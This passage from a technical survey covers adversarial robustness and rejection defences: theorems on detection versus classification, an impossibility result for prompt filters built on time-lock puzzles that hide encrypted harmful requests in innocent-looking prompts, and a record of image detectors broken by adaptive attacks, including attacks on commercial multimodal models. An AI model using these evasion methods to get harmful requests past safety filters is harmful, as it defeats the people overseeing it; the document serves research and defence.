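Robust accuracy may also have a ceiling that no defence can pass. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 changes with model size, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic data. They predict that it will level off near 90% against L∞ attacks. From a small test with images that had fooled their best model, they estimated that human performance also levels off near 90%, because some attacks alter an image so much that its original label no longer fits. If they are right, a detector with 95% robust accuracy at 16/255 would imply a classifier that outperforms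 people at 8/255.

### Does the slow classifier matter?

The main objection to the check is that nobody could run the implied classifier. It would have to search around each image for an input the detector accepts, which is an optimisation problem over thousands of pixel values. For a neural network, no known method is guaranteed to find a solution in reasonable time. A detector might therefore be excellent even though no practical classifier is nearly as good.

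Tramèr answers that computing time does not seem to be what limits classifiers. The construction uses an already trained detector, so it needs no additional training data, and there is evidence that data is scarcer than computing. Schmidt and colleagues proved for a simple artificial task that robust classification needs more data than ordinary classification, however much computing power is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is with new ones. Bartoldson and colleagues' predictions also suggest that larger training runs would bring only slow gains. But the implied classifier uses its unlimited computing on each input after training, which none of this evidence tests directly. Researchers have also constructed artificial tasks in which robust classification is possible only with an impractical amount of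 computing.

Certified defences offer another test of the theory, because their accuracy figures come from proofs and so cannot overstate robustness. A certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, so the theorem implies a slow detector with 39% at 8/255. Sheikholeslami and colleagues' certified detector, which is fast enough to use, reached 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector 32% at 16/255. One would expect this if the factor of two were detection's whole advantage. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because unlimited computing clearly helps certification. With it, one could in principle check every input within the budget. The agreement could also partly reflect how far both kinds of proof had advanced at the time.

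Both proofs also need a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. For adversarial patch attacks, which alter one connected region of an image, the number of pixels in that region is not such a distance. Changing a small patch in one corner and then another in the opposite corner alters two separate regions, which no single patch of their combined size could do, so the second case of the proof fails. Edit distance between texts is a proper metric, so the first theorem would cover an attacker who may change only a few characters. It does not cover someone writing a jailbreak, who can submit any text, because there is no original to stay close to and so no distance limit to halve.

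A detector that fails the check could still work as claimed, and its developer could in principle have found a better way to build robust classifiers. Tramèr recommends that the developer state this implication openly, so that others examine the detector as closely as they would examine the classifier.

### When rejection does give a guarantee

In Tramèr's setting, the defender fixes the rejection rule, and the attacker then needs only one input that defeats it. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) reverses this order. The learner trains a classifier h, the attacker submits a batch of inputs with full knowledge of h, and the learner then decides which inputs to reject. The attacker may submit any inputs, with no perturbation budget.

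Seeing the batch before deciding what to reject helps because an attacker can repeat one error many times. Suppose the correct rule is that numbers from 1.9 to 5.1 are positive, but the learner's positive training examples all lie between 2 and 5, and it chooses the interval from 2 to 5. The attacker fills the batch with copies of 1.95, which this interval wrongly labels negative. If the learner had fixed its rejection rule in advance and accepted 1.95, every copy would be an error. After seeing the batch, the learner can find that an interval from 1.9 to 5 fits the training data just as well but disagrees with its chosen interval on a large part of the batch. It then rejects the inputs on which the two intervals disagree.

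The algorithm, Rejectron, repeatedly looks for a rule c that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on many accepted inputs in the batch, then rejects every input on which c and h differ. It stops when no such rule is left. At that point h is wrong on few accepted inputs, because the correct rule f always agrees with h on the training data and would otherwise be a suitable c. Since Rejectron never rejects a training example, it also rejects few new inputs from the same source as the training data.

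With n training examples and n inputs in the batch, the following bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for both the share of the batch that the system accepts and mislabels and the share of natural inputs that it rejects:

ε* = √( (2d/n) · log₂ 2n ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

Here ε* is an error rate, not the perturbation budget. The number d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the set of possible rules is. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. For intervals on a line, it is 2. With n at 100,000 and δ at 1%, ε* is about 2.7%.

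The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The correct rule belongs to a known set with a limited VC dimension.
- The correct rule is the same in training and in use.
- The learner can find the rule in the set that best fits any given data.
- The learner sees a large batch of unlabelled inputs before deciding what to reject.

If the best rule in the set is still wrong on a share η of inputs, no algorithm can in general keep errors and rejections below the order of √η. Even under the original assumptions, halving the guaranteed rate takes roughly four times as many training examples and four times as many inputs in the batch. For a large neural network, d can exceed the number of training images, and the bound is then above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues ran small experiments on handwritten letters, in which the simplest version of a related algorithm kept accuracy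 high. It rejected mostly repeated errors in one test and mostly capital letters that had been absent from training in another.

None of this contradicts Tramèr. The attacker may still get wrong answers on 2.7% of a batch of 100,000, or 2,700 inputs, and a single attack hidden among ordinary inputs may be one of them. The theorem also does not limit how many of the attacker's own inputs the system rejects. It is more useful for a service that can review a day's uploads together, such as a filter for illegal images, than for one that must answer each input immediately and where a single mistake is serious.

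### Detecting an attack or answering it anyway

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares two defences that both allow refusal. In each, a trainer publishes a model f, an attacker submits a batch of inputs, and the defender can flag the batch. If the defender doesn't flag it, a defence by detection lets f's answers stand, while a defence by mitigation returns new answers of its own. All parties have limited computing time, and the attacker and the defender see fewer samples than the trainer.

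For classification, detection and mitigation are equivalent. A defender can turn a detection defence into a mitigation defence by returning f's answers together with the flag. To convert in the other direction, the defender uses the mitigation defence to compute new answers and flags the batch if too many differ from f's. This second conversion works because each input has only one correct label, so if the new answers are mostly correct, a large disagreement means that f is wrong.

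Both conversions add little computation, need few extra samples, and require no perturbation budget. They avoid the slow search in Tramèr's construction, but the result is weaker because the mitigating defender may still refuse to answer, whereas Tramèr's classifier must always answer. No one yet knows whether an efficient conversion to such a classifier exists, and Tramèr considers it implausible, at least with the same approach.

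The equivalence does not hold for generation, where an input can have many valid outputs, so disagreement between two outputs no longer shows that one is wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task in which mitigation is possible and detection is not. Its inputs have levels of difficulty, and a correct answer to one question is a harder question. The attacker feeds the model its own answers until the model fails, and uses encryption to hide how hard the final question is. A defender with fresh data, about the square root of the number of training samples, can answer that question correctly, but no efficient detector can recognise it as an attack.

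The result shows that detecting an attack can be strictly harder than giving a good answer, but not that this happens with ordinary questions to a language model. It uses a task designed for the proof and assumes that three cryptographic tools are secure: encryption that allows computation on encrypted data, short proofs that reveal nothing but their own correctness, and digital signatures that nobody can forge.

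### Can any filter screen prompts?

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to study filters for language models. Their main theorem concerns filters that check each prompt before the model sees it. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts for it such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

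The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. The standard example is to compute

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as anyone knows, has to square r over and over, t times in a row, and extra computers do not help. In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request so that reading it requires the puzzle's solution, and hides the result in the seemingly random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but the filter does not.

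The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, that the filter is much faster than the model, and that the filter's developer can query the model but cannot inspect its parameters. Most importantly, the proof uses a model built to detect hidden requests and follow them. In two stronger versions, even a filter with more computing time than the model fails, but the attacker must use either a secret key shared with the model or the model's public key.

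Ball and colleagues also prove that for any model, there is another whose outputs are harmful by some standard but which no efficient filter can tell apart from the original's, even if the filter runs longer than the model. They construct the standard of harm as well, and applying it requires solving a puzzle that no efficient filter can solve. They acknowledge that filtering outputs is easy where harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem matters for outputs whose consequences are hard to judge, such as a complicated business plan.

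From these results they conclude that external filters cannot make a model safe without access to its internals. The theorems support this for a developer who wants a guarantee that holds for every possible model, including one that may be working against its users. They do not show that filters must fail on a particular model that nobody designed to hide requests. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their models are contrived, but point out that weaknesses once thought artificial have led to major thefts, including one of more than $60 million in Ethereum cryptocurrency in 2016. The condition about speed is also common in practice, since a filter is usually much smaller than the model it protects and needs much less compute. Whenever the two differ in ability, there can be prompts that the model can interpret and the filter cannot, even without cryptography.

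## Which image detectors were overturned after publication?

Researchers have to attack a particular detector to find out whether it fails, because a theorem about worst cases cannot show this. In seven papers published between 2017 and 2024, researchers re-tested 42 defences, and 40 did worse than their developers had reported, most of them far worse. More than 30 of those 40 had passed peer review. Of the 42 defences, 22 were rejection defences, nearly all for images, and none of these performed as well as reported.

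### What "broken" means

Researchers call a defence broken only when an attack stays within the perturbation budget and level of access that the defence's developers chose, and succeeds much more often than they reported. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

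A broken defence may still stop some attacks. Tramèr and colleagues set out to check whether developers had tested their defences properly, and did not try to reduce every model to 0% accuracy. They also leave open whether a better defence based on the same idea could work.

The accuracy that survives an attack does not always come from the defence. Mixup inference blends each image with other images before classifying it. Its developers reported about 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own adaptive attack, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues reduced that to 43.9%, only slightly above the 42.5% that the underlying adversarially trained model scores without blending.

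Some papers report distance, which is how much an attacker has to change each image, instead of accuracy. Distance is the useful measure when changes can be any size, because every attack should then succeed eventually. A good defence would increase the distance until people could see the changes.

### Ten methods in 2017

Carlini and Wagner took ten detection methods from the first seven papers on the subject. Their attack needed an average L2 distance of 2.05 against an unprotected MNIST classifier.

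Grosse and colleagues retrained a classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. It caught 98.5% of the attacks made on the original classifier by someone unaware of the defence, and it labelled half of the rest correctly. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at the retrained classifier, it caught none, and the average distance between the original and adversarial images rose only to 2.26. Gong and colleagues trained a separate detector that recognised attacks with 98% accuracy when the attacker was unaware of it, but it also stopped none of the attacks aimed at it. On CIFAR-10, which neither group claimed to protect, the method had to reject 40% of harmless images to catch 70% of attacks.

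Metzen and colleagues designed their detector for CIFAR-10. Fooling the detector as well as the classifier raised the average distance between the original and altered images by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the two still looked identical.

Feinman and colleagues' kernel density estimation, which measures how typical an image's internal values are, did better on MNIST, where evading it raised the distance to 3.81, a just noticeable change. On CIFAR-10 it was useless even against attackers who did not know about it. For 80% of the images, the altered version looked more typical of its new class than the original did of its own. Evading Feinman and colleagues' other method, dropout randomisation, raised the distance on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, but the changes stayed invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken.

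Grosse and colleagues also proposed a statistical test that compares a suspect set of images with a set of natural images and estimates whether both come from the same source. Although the attacker did not try to evade it, the test could not distinguish 100 attacked MNIST digits from natural ones, and it failed on CIFAR-10 even with all 10,000 test images.

Three methods used principal components, the directions along which a collection of images or internal values varies most. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector looked for unusual activity in an image's minor components, and Li and Li's chain of detectors applied principal component analysis to a network's inner layers. Bhagoji and colleagues kept only the main components of each image and classified every image rather than rejecting any. With 25 components, their network was nearly three times as hard to attack as the same network with all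 784. Yet it was easier to attack than almost any ordinary convolutional network, the standard design for images, so the gain came from starting with a weak model.

The tenth method, also by Li and Li, blurs the image by averaging each 3 by 3 block of pixels. This undid 80% of the simplest attacks when the attacker didn't know about the blur. But an attacker who knows about it can treat it as one more layer of the network, because it is a fixed calculation. Attacks that did this needed no larger changes to the image than were needed without the blur.

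Five of the ten methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Six did much worse than their developers believed, even when the attacker did not know a detector was in use.

Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because the developers had not released their code. A poor copy could make a defence look weaker than it is. Several copies matched the original detectors' success against simple attacks, which makes this problem less likely for them. The copy of Metzen and colleagues' detector is less certain to be faithful, because Carlini and Wagner found it very difficult to train against their stronger attack.

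### One detector among nine defences in 2018

In 2018, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, accepted nine defences that claimed to withstand white-box attackers but offered no proof. Athalye and colleagues studied all nine and found that seven relied on gradient masking, which makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. The remaining two defences used forms of adversarial training, and their claims stood. The stronger of them kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of size 0.031 (about 8/255).

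Only one of the nine was a detector. Ma, Li and colleagues had proposed a score called local intrinsic dimensionality, which describes how an input's nearest neighbours are spread around it:

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · Σ log(rᵢ / rₖ) ]⁻¹, summed over i from 1 to k

Here rᵢ is the distance from x to its i-th nearest neighbour in a batch of clean images, measured on the internal values of one layer, and k is the number of neighbours. A high score means the neighbours are all about equally far away. For example, three nearest neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give a score of about 1.4, while distances of 3, 3.5 and 4 give about 7.1. Ma and colleagues found higher scores for attacked images than for natural ones, and trained a simple classifier on the scores from all layers to separate the two.

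The detector's designers also tried to evade it with an attack that penalised a high detector score, but this attack never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues ignored the score and ran an ordinary attack on the classifier, aiming for high confidence in the wrong label. With changes of at most 0.015 in L∞, the classifier's accuracy fell to 2%. The detector passed 97% of the attacked images as harmless, compared with 98% of untouched ones.

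Ma and colleagues told Athalye's team that they had meant the score as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence. But they had argued in their paper that the detector was hard to evade, and the attack refuted that claim.

### Five detectors among thirteen defences in 2020

By 2020, most developers were attacking their own defences before publication. Carlini (2020) reports in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that only three of the thirteen papers he, Tramèr and colleagues had just re-tested lacked an adaptive attack. The team still circumvented all thirteen defences. They had code for every defence, and the developers of twelve confirmed the results.

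Five of the thirteen defences detect attacks. Roth and colleagues' noise-based detector caught none of the final attacks. Another detector, for speech recognition, transcribes the first part of a recording separately and compares the result with the same part of the full transcript. Fooling it took a median change of 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for an unprotected system.

In Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's generative classifier, one network turns the image into a random code for each possible class, and two others rebuild the image and its label from that code. The classifier picks the class with the best overall score. A detector then rejects the image if its class probabilities are far from the average for that class. In the developers' tests, standard attacks could not bring accuracy to zero even with very large budgets.

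On CIFAR-10, the classifier uses features that a separate, pretrained network extracts from the image. Tramèr and colleagues therefore altered each image until its features matched those of a real image from a different class. Anything the defence calculates from those features then looks normal, including the class probabilities that the detector checks. The attack succeeded every time with perturbations of up to 8/255.

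On MNIST, each attacked digit fooled the system about 90% of the time. The remaining attempts probably failed by chance, because the random codes made the classifier mislabel even clean digits up to 10% of the time. When Tramèr and colleagues held the random codes constant, every attack worked.

Asymmetrical adversarial training, by Yin, Kolouri and Rohde, uses one detector per class. They train each detector to give high scores to images of its own class and low scores to images of other classes, even after an attacker has altered the images. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected this defence to resist their attacks.

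The detectors can work in two ways. In the first, an ordinary classifier chooses the label, and the detector for that class accepts or rejects it. This system's robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 5% false positives. In the second, the detector with the highest score supplies the label, and the system rejects the image if that score is low. Its robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. This was the best result of any detector in the round, but adversarial training without a detector does better.

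*Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, by Hu, Yu and colleagues, detects attacked images with two tests. The first checks that random noise barely changes the classifier's output, and the second checks that an attack can change the image's label in only a few steps. Natural images should pass both. An attacked image just past the border between two classes fails the first test, while one pushed far past the border fails the second because changing its label takes too many steps. In the developers' experiments with a perturbation budget of 0.1, one version of projected gradient descent succeeded 8.5% of the time and another about 32%.

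The defence works only if no attacked image can pass both tests. Tramèr and colleagues searched for one that could:

1. Alter the image until the classifier gives a wrong label with high confidence.
2. Try the image halfway between this one and the original.
3. If it withstands noise but takes too many steps to attack, move back towards the original. If it takes few steps but does not withstand noise, move the other way.
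4. Keep halving the interval until an image passes both tests. If one fails both, start again with a new attacked image.

Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector rejected none of the attacked images.

### Four more detectors in 2021

Bryniarski and colleagues designed their attack specifically for detectors and tried it on four that had appeared at leading conferences:

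- The honeypot defence, by Shan and colleagues, plants patterns in the classifier during training that are easy for an attack to find. The detector rejects inputs that produce internal values like those of a planted pattern.
- Dense-layer analysis, by Sperl and colleagues, uses a second network to read the classifier's internal values, much as Metzen and colleagues' detector did.
- The sensitivity inconsistency detector, by Tian and colleagues, compares the classifier with a second one that sees a mathematically transformed copy of the image. The two should disagree more about attacked images.
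- The steganalysis detector, by Liu and colleagues, borrows a method for finding messages hidden in pictures. It looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels.

Within an L∞ distance of 0.01 and at 5% false positives, the new attack succeeded 100% of the time against the honeypot defence, compared with about 2% implied by the developers' figures. It succeeded 83% of the time against dense-layer analysis (the developers' figures implied at most 13%), 93% against the sensitivity detector (at most 9%) and 99% against steganalysis (3%). With the more common limit of about 8/255, it succeeded every time against all four.

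The conditions favoured the defenders, since Bryniarski and colleagues tested each defence on the dataset where it performed best and had to produce a particular wrong label each time. The developers of the honeypot defence and of dense-layer analysis checked the altered images and confirmed that they worked. The evidence against steganalysis is weaker because Bryniarski and colleagues rewrote that detector, replaced its final classifier with a small neural network, and left out the more elaborate of its two sets of pixel measurements. They describe all four detectors as previously unbroken, although Carlini had published a partial break of the honeypot defence in 2020.

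*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) takes up the problem from the defender's side and trains the detector on attacks aimed at it.

### Detectors that remember past queries

All the image detectors described so far judge each input on its own and try to stop attackers who know the model's parameters. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed a detector that looks instead for the runs of similar queries that black-box attackers send. The paper claimed only that the scheme, combined with existing protection against transferred attacks, "might offer black-box robustness".

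The original detector kept a separate history for each account and banned accounts that sent suspicious queries, so an attacker could open more accounts. A successor, Blacklight, keeps one history for all users. It reduces each image to a set of short codes called hashes and rejects any image that shares too many of them with an earlier one. Its developers reported that no attack succeeded, even when the attacker rotated, shifted or added noise to each query. The service would have to clear its history about once a day, but they estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to succeed.

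Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that every rejection gives the attacker information. Their attack first sends queries to estimate how similar two images can be before the system rejects a query. It then keeps its queries just far enough apart to avoid rejection but close enough to reveal how the classifier behaves.

Feng and colleagues improved six existing attacks in this way and tried them on four defences, which stayed active throughout: the original detector, Blacklight, another image detector called PIHA, and a detector for malicious software. Before the improvements, the best attack succeeded nearly 0% of the time against the strongest defence. Afterwards, the best attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against each of the four. They also tested several changes to the defences, but the attacks still succeeded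 at a high rate.

### AI-Guardian and Sabre

Carlini next attacked two defences published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference. Neither rejects inputs, but both were reported to have very high robustness.

AI-Guardian (2023) replaces some pixels of every image with a secret pattern. The developers train the classifier to give scrambled labels to images that contain the pattern, and the server unscrambles the labels. Adversarial images that an attacker develops by studying the public model without the pattern should fail on the server.

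Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered the defence's secrets by querying the system. For example, if changing a pixel never changes the output, the pattern must cover that pixel. In tests on 100 models with different secrets, the method recovered every secret perfectly. The developers had claimed 98% robustness. On their official MNIST models, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% and produced the chosen wrong label 92% of the time. GPT-4 wrote all the attack code under Carlini's direction.

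Sabre (2024) filters each image before an adversarially trained classifier sees it. Its developers reported that it cut the success of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 29% to 11%. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, broke four successive versions of the code:

- Carlini changed one line that had been hiding the useful gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%.
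- The developers added a step that rounds pixel values. After another one-line change, every attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded, though on a model that Carlini had trained with their code.
- They released a new version and their own trained model, which appeared to have 90% robust accuracy. Carlini ignored the rounding while searching for attacks, restored it for the final test, and again reached 0%.
- They removed the rounding. Following the gradient now raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed the direction of the search. Accuracy fell to 4%, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

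The second version of Sabre kept some robustness on MNIST, where it rounded every pixel to black or white and attacks succeeded only 21% of the time. But an earlier paper had reported a 13% attack success rate against this kind of rounding alone, so the rest of Sabre seems to have added nothing.

| Round | Defences tested | Of which reject inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | 8 | Five added nothing, three a little, two helped only on simple data |
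| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | 1 | Six failed completely, one partly, two stood |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | 5 | All fell below their claims, most of them to near zero |
| Bryniarski and colleagues, 2021 | 4 | 4 | Attack success rose from at most 13% to at least 83% |
| Feng and colleagues, 2023 | 4 | 4 | Attack success rose from near 0% for the best defence to near 100% for all |
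| Carlini, 2023 | 1 | 0 | Claimed robustness of 98%, accuracy of 0% after attack |
| Carlini, 2024 | 1, in four versions | 0 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 between 0% and 4% |

Adversarial attacks have since succeeded against commercial products as well as research classifiers. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attacked multimodal models, which answer written questions about images. They used ordinary projected gradient descent on publicly available image models to alter pictures, then sent the pictures to commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to disguise a person's identity or get past a filter for sexual content, the attacks succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the task. The researchers describe the robustness of machine vision as "still largely unsolved".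 They attacked the products as deployed, so their results do not show how any particular detector performed.

### How attackers choose their targets

Attackers choose which defences to study, so 40 failures out of 42 is not a failure rate for defences in general. Carlini says he picked AI-Guardian because a top conference had accepted it and it was "obviously insecure". By his estimate, researchers publish hundreds of defences against adversarial examples every year, so anyone looking for a weak one will find it. Failed attacks are also harder to publish than successful ones, so some defences may have survived attacks that nobody reported.

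The 2017 and 2018 rounds are less open to this objection. Carlini and Wagner examined the first seven detection papers to appear, regardless of quality. Athalye and colleagues covered every defence at one conference except two with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. All nine rejection defences tested in these rounds failed, but nine is a small sample, and all of them date from the field's first years.

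The 2020 round falls somewhere in between. Tramèr and colleagues considered only defences accepted by ICLR or one of two other leading conferences. If two defences rested on the same idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way, they kept one. They chose some for their apparent strength, and they reported on every defence they had initially selected. The thirteen defences they selected are still a small share of the field. Carlini estimates that each of the three conferences had received between fifty and a hundred defence papers in its most recent year.

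Carlini argues that reviewers tend to reject a defence unless its paper claims high accuracy against every kind of attacker, and that nearly all such claims are wrong. He thinks good papers with narrower claims exist, but that conferences do not accept them. An attacker who picks targets from conference programmes will therefore mostly find defences with overstated claims.

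## Why did the authors' own tests miss the break?

Most developers of the overturned defences had tested them before publication, and by 2020 most had also tried to defeat them. Athalye and colleagues had to develop several new techniques to break defences in 2018, but two years later Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen with tools that were already well known. They concluded that the fault lay in how researchers used these tools. Some of the clearest examples below come from defences that classify every input, but developers test those in much the same way as detectors.

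### Attacks that were too weak

The performance of Metzen and colleagues' detector depended heavily on the test attack. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, it caught 99% of simple attacks but only 81% of stronger ones, with a 28% false positive rate. One of the simple attacks was the fast gradient sign method, which its inventors designed to show that neural networks behave almost linearly, not to produce strong attacks.

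Li and Li's chain of detectors also did better in their own tests than in later ones. On ImageNet, its first stage caught 80% of the examples from an early attack without rejecting any harmless images. When Carlini and Wagner trained the same stage on their own attack, it caught 62% of the adversarial examples on MNIST and rejected 37% of the harmless images.

Developers can also run a strong attack too briefly. One of the thirteen defences from 2020 combines several networks that its developers trained to make different mistakes. They reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.01, after trying a long list of attacks. Three of these were close relatives of projected gradient descent, and each ran for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack a little at a time:

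- Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%.
- Running 50 steps cut it to 20%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%.
- Repeating the attack three times on each image cut it to 7%.
- A different algorithm, which starts from a heavily altered image and moves back towards the original, cut it to 5%, and a few repeats brought it to zero.

Weak test attacks are also common in research on backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training. *SoK* (2025) reports that developers test only a small fraction of backdoor defences against recent attacks. The newest of the five most common test attacks dates from 2021.

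### An accident of the data

A detector can also pass a test because of a quirk in the dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector relies on an image's least important principal components, where they found that attacked images had unusually large values. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels and therefore 784 components.

They traced the cause to the border of the MNIST images, where the pixels are almost always black because each digit sits in the centre of a larger square. The last 74 components consist mostly of these border pixels and together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training images. A standard attack changes pixels wherever this helps, including at the border, where even a faint grey is abnormal. The detector was picking up these changes to the border.

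Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between attacked and natural images on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank margin. Even on MNIST, an attacker can evade the detector by altering only the more important principal components. Hendrycks and Gimpel's observation was correct for MNIST but does not apply to adversarial examples in general.

### A badly scaled objective

Sometimes an attack takes the detector into account and still fails because its loss is hard to optimise. Dropout randomisation, which runs a network many times with random parts switched off, measures how much the outputs vary:

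U(x) = average of ‖F(x)‖² − ‖average of F(x)‖²

Here F(x) is the list of class probabilities from one run. If every run gives the same probabilities, U is 0. If half the runs on a two-class problem give (1, 0) and the other half give (0, 1), the average squared length is 1 and the squared length of the average is 0.5. U is the difference, 0.5, which is far above the detector's threshold of 0.02.

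Carlini and Wagner's first attack, which left 60% detected, failed because U depends on probabilities instead of logits. With two classes, a gap of 2 between the logits gives the less likely class a probability of 12%, while a gap of 20 gives it about two in a billion. The slope of U can therefore change by many orders of magnitude during a search, and no single constant c works throughout.

Their second attack, which succeeded 98% of the time, left out U and averaged the usual logit loss over K copies of the network, each with different parts switched off:

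ℓ′(x′) = (1/K) · Σ ℓⱼ(x′), summed over j from 1 to K

If K is large enough and all K copies give the target label, a fresh random copy very probably will too, and then the runs agree. The defence still had some effect, raising the average distance on MNIST from 2.05 to 3.68.

Hu, Yu and colleagues' attack code had a scaling problem. Projected gradient descent with an L∞ budget normally uses only the sign of each slope, which makes every step the same size, but their version used the slopes themselves. When a classifier is confident, the slopes of the usual loss can be as small as 0.00001, so the image hardly changes. This explains why their attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with that loss and about 32% with a loss based on logits. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because the two losses usually give results within a few percentage points of each other. Hu and colleagues told them the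 sign had been left out on purpose. Their detector counts the steps of the same attack to judge how close an image is to a border, so leaving out the sign probably weakened the defence as well as the test.

### Gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues found three causes of gradient masking in the 2018 defences: operations such as rounding that have no useful slope, randomness, and very long calculations in which slopes become extremely small or extremely large.

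Thermometer encoding is an example of the first. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.65 and 0.66 both become 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the code unchanged, so the slope is zero. The developers designed an attack for these codes, used it for adversarial training, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

Another result in their paper should have made them doubt this figure. Images that fooled an ordinary adversarially trained model reduced their model's accuracy to 67%. A white-box attacker could use those same images, so accuracy under the best white-box attack can't be higher than 67%. Athalye and colleagues attacked the model using the real codes to compute the network's output and a smooth approximation of them to compute the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training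 without the encoding. The model had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

Developers may also misread the signs of masking. Verma and Swami reported that their defence, which combines many networks, had almost 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. They cited the fall in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence that it did not mask gradients. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can be right more than 10% of the time on ten equally common classes. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to redundant operations that made the gradient numerically unstable. By removing those operations and using a better loss, they cut accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from 57% to under 5%.

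### Objectives that reward the wrong result

An attack can also fail when its loss is easy to optimise. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss inconsistent if its best possible value does not guarantee a successful attack, which means that even a perfect search could fail.

Their example is asymmetrical adversarial training, the defence with one detector per class. They thought that its developers "seemed to have done everything right", including a well-motivated adaptive attack. In the version with a separate classifier, this attack first made the classifier give a wrong label. It then maximised

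max hᵢ(x′), over every class i except the correct one

where hᵢ is the score from the detector for class i. But the defence only consults the detector for the class that the classifier chose. Suppose the classifier now labels a cat "dog", the dog detector gives −1, the horse detector gives 2, and the system rejects scores below 0. The attack can raise its loss from 2 to 5 by making the image look more like a horse, and the system will still reject it.

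Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class, made the classifier output it, and then raised the score of that class's detector. They repeated this for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. This attack reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

Standard automated attacks can have the same fault. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines defences that give a classifier extra "dummy" classes to absorb attacked inputs. An ordinary attack alters the input to make any other class outscore the correct one, and a dummy class's score is the easiest to raise. The attacked input therefore tends to end up in a dummy class, which does the defender no harm, so the test overestimates robustness.

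### A full case: *The Odds are Odd*

In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) proposed a detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how the logits change. They had noticed that when an attack changes the classifier's label from "cat" to "dog", the altered image is usually surrounded by images still labelled "cat". Noise therefore tends to move the logits back towards "cat". It rarely restores the label, but the direction they move can reveal the attack and even suggest the correct class.

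Let y be the class that the classifier chose, i any other class, Z the logits and η the noise. For each i the detector computes

T(x) = E[ (Z(x + η)ᵢ − Z(x + η)_y) − (Z(x)ᵢ − Z(x)_y) ]

where E means the average over many random samples of noise. In other words, T is the amount by which noise shrinks the lead of class y over class i.

Some classes are easier to confuse than others, so a normal value of T for "dog" and "cat" may be abnormal for "dog" and "lorry". Roth and colleagues therefore rescaled T and set a separate threshold for every ordered pair of classes, or 90 thresholds for ten classes. The detector rejects an image if T exceeds the threshold for any of the nine classes the classifier did not choose. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, it caught 99.1% of the adversarial examples made with standard projected gradient descent and rejected 0.2% of clean images.

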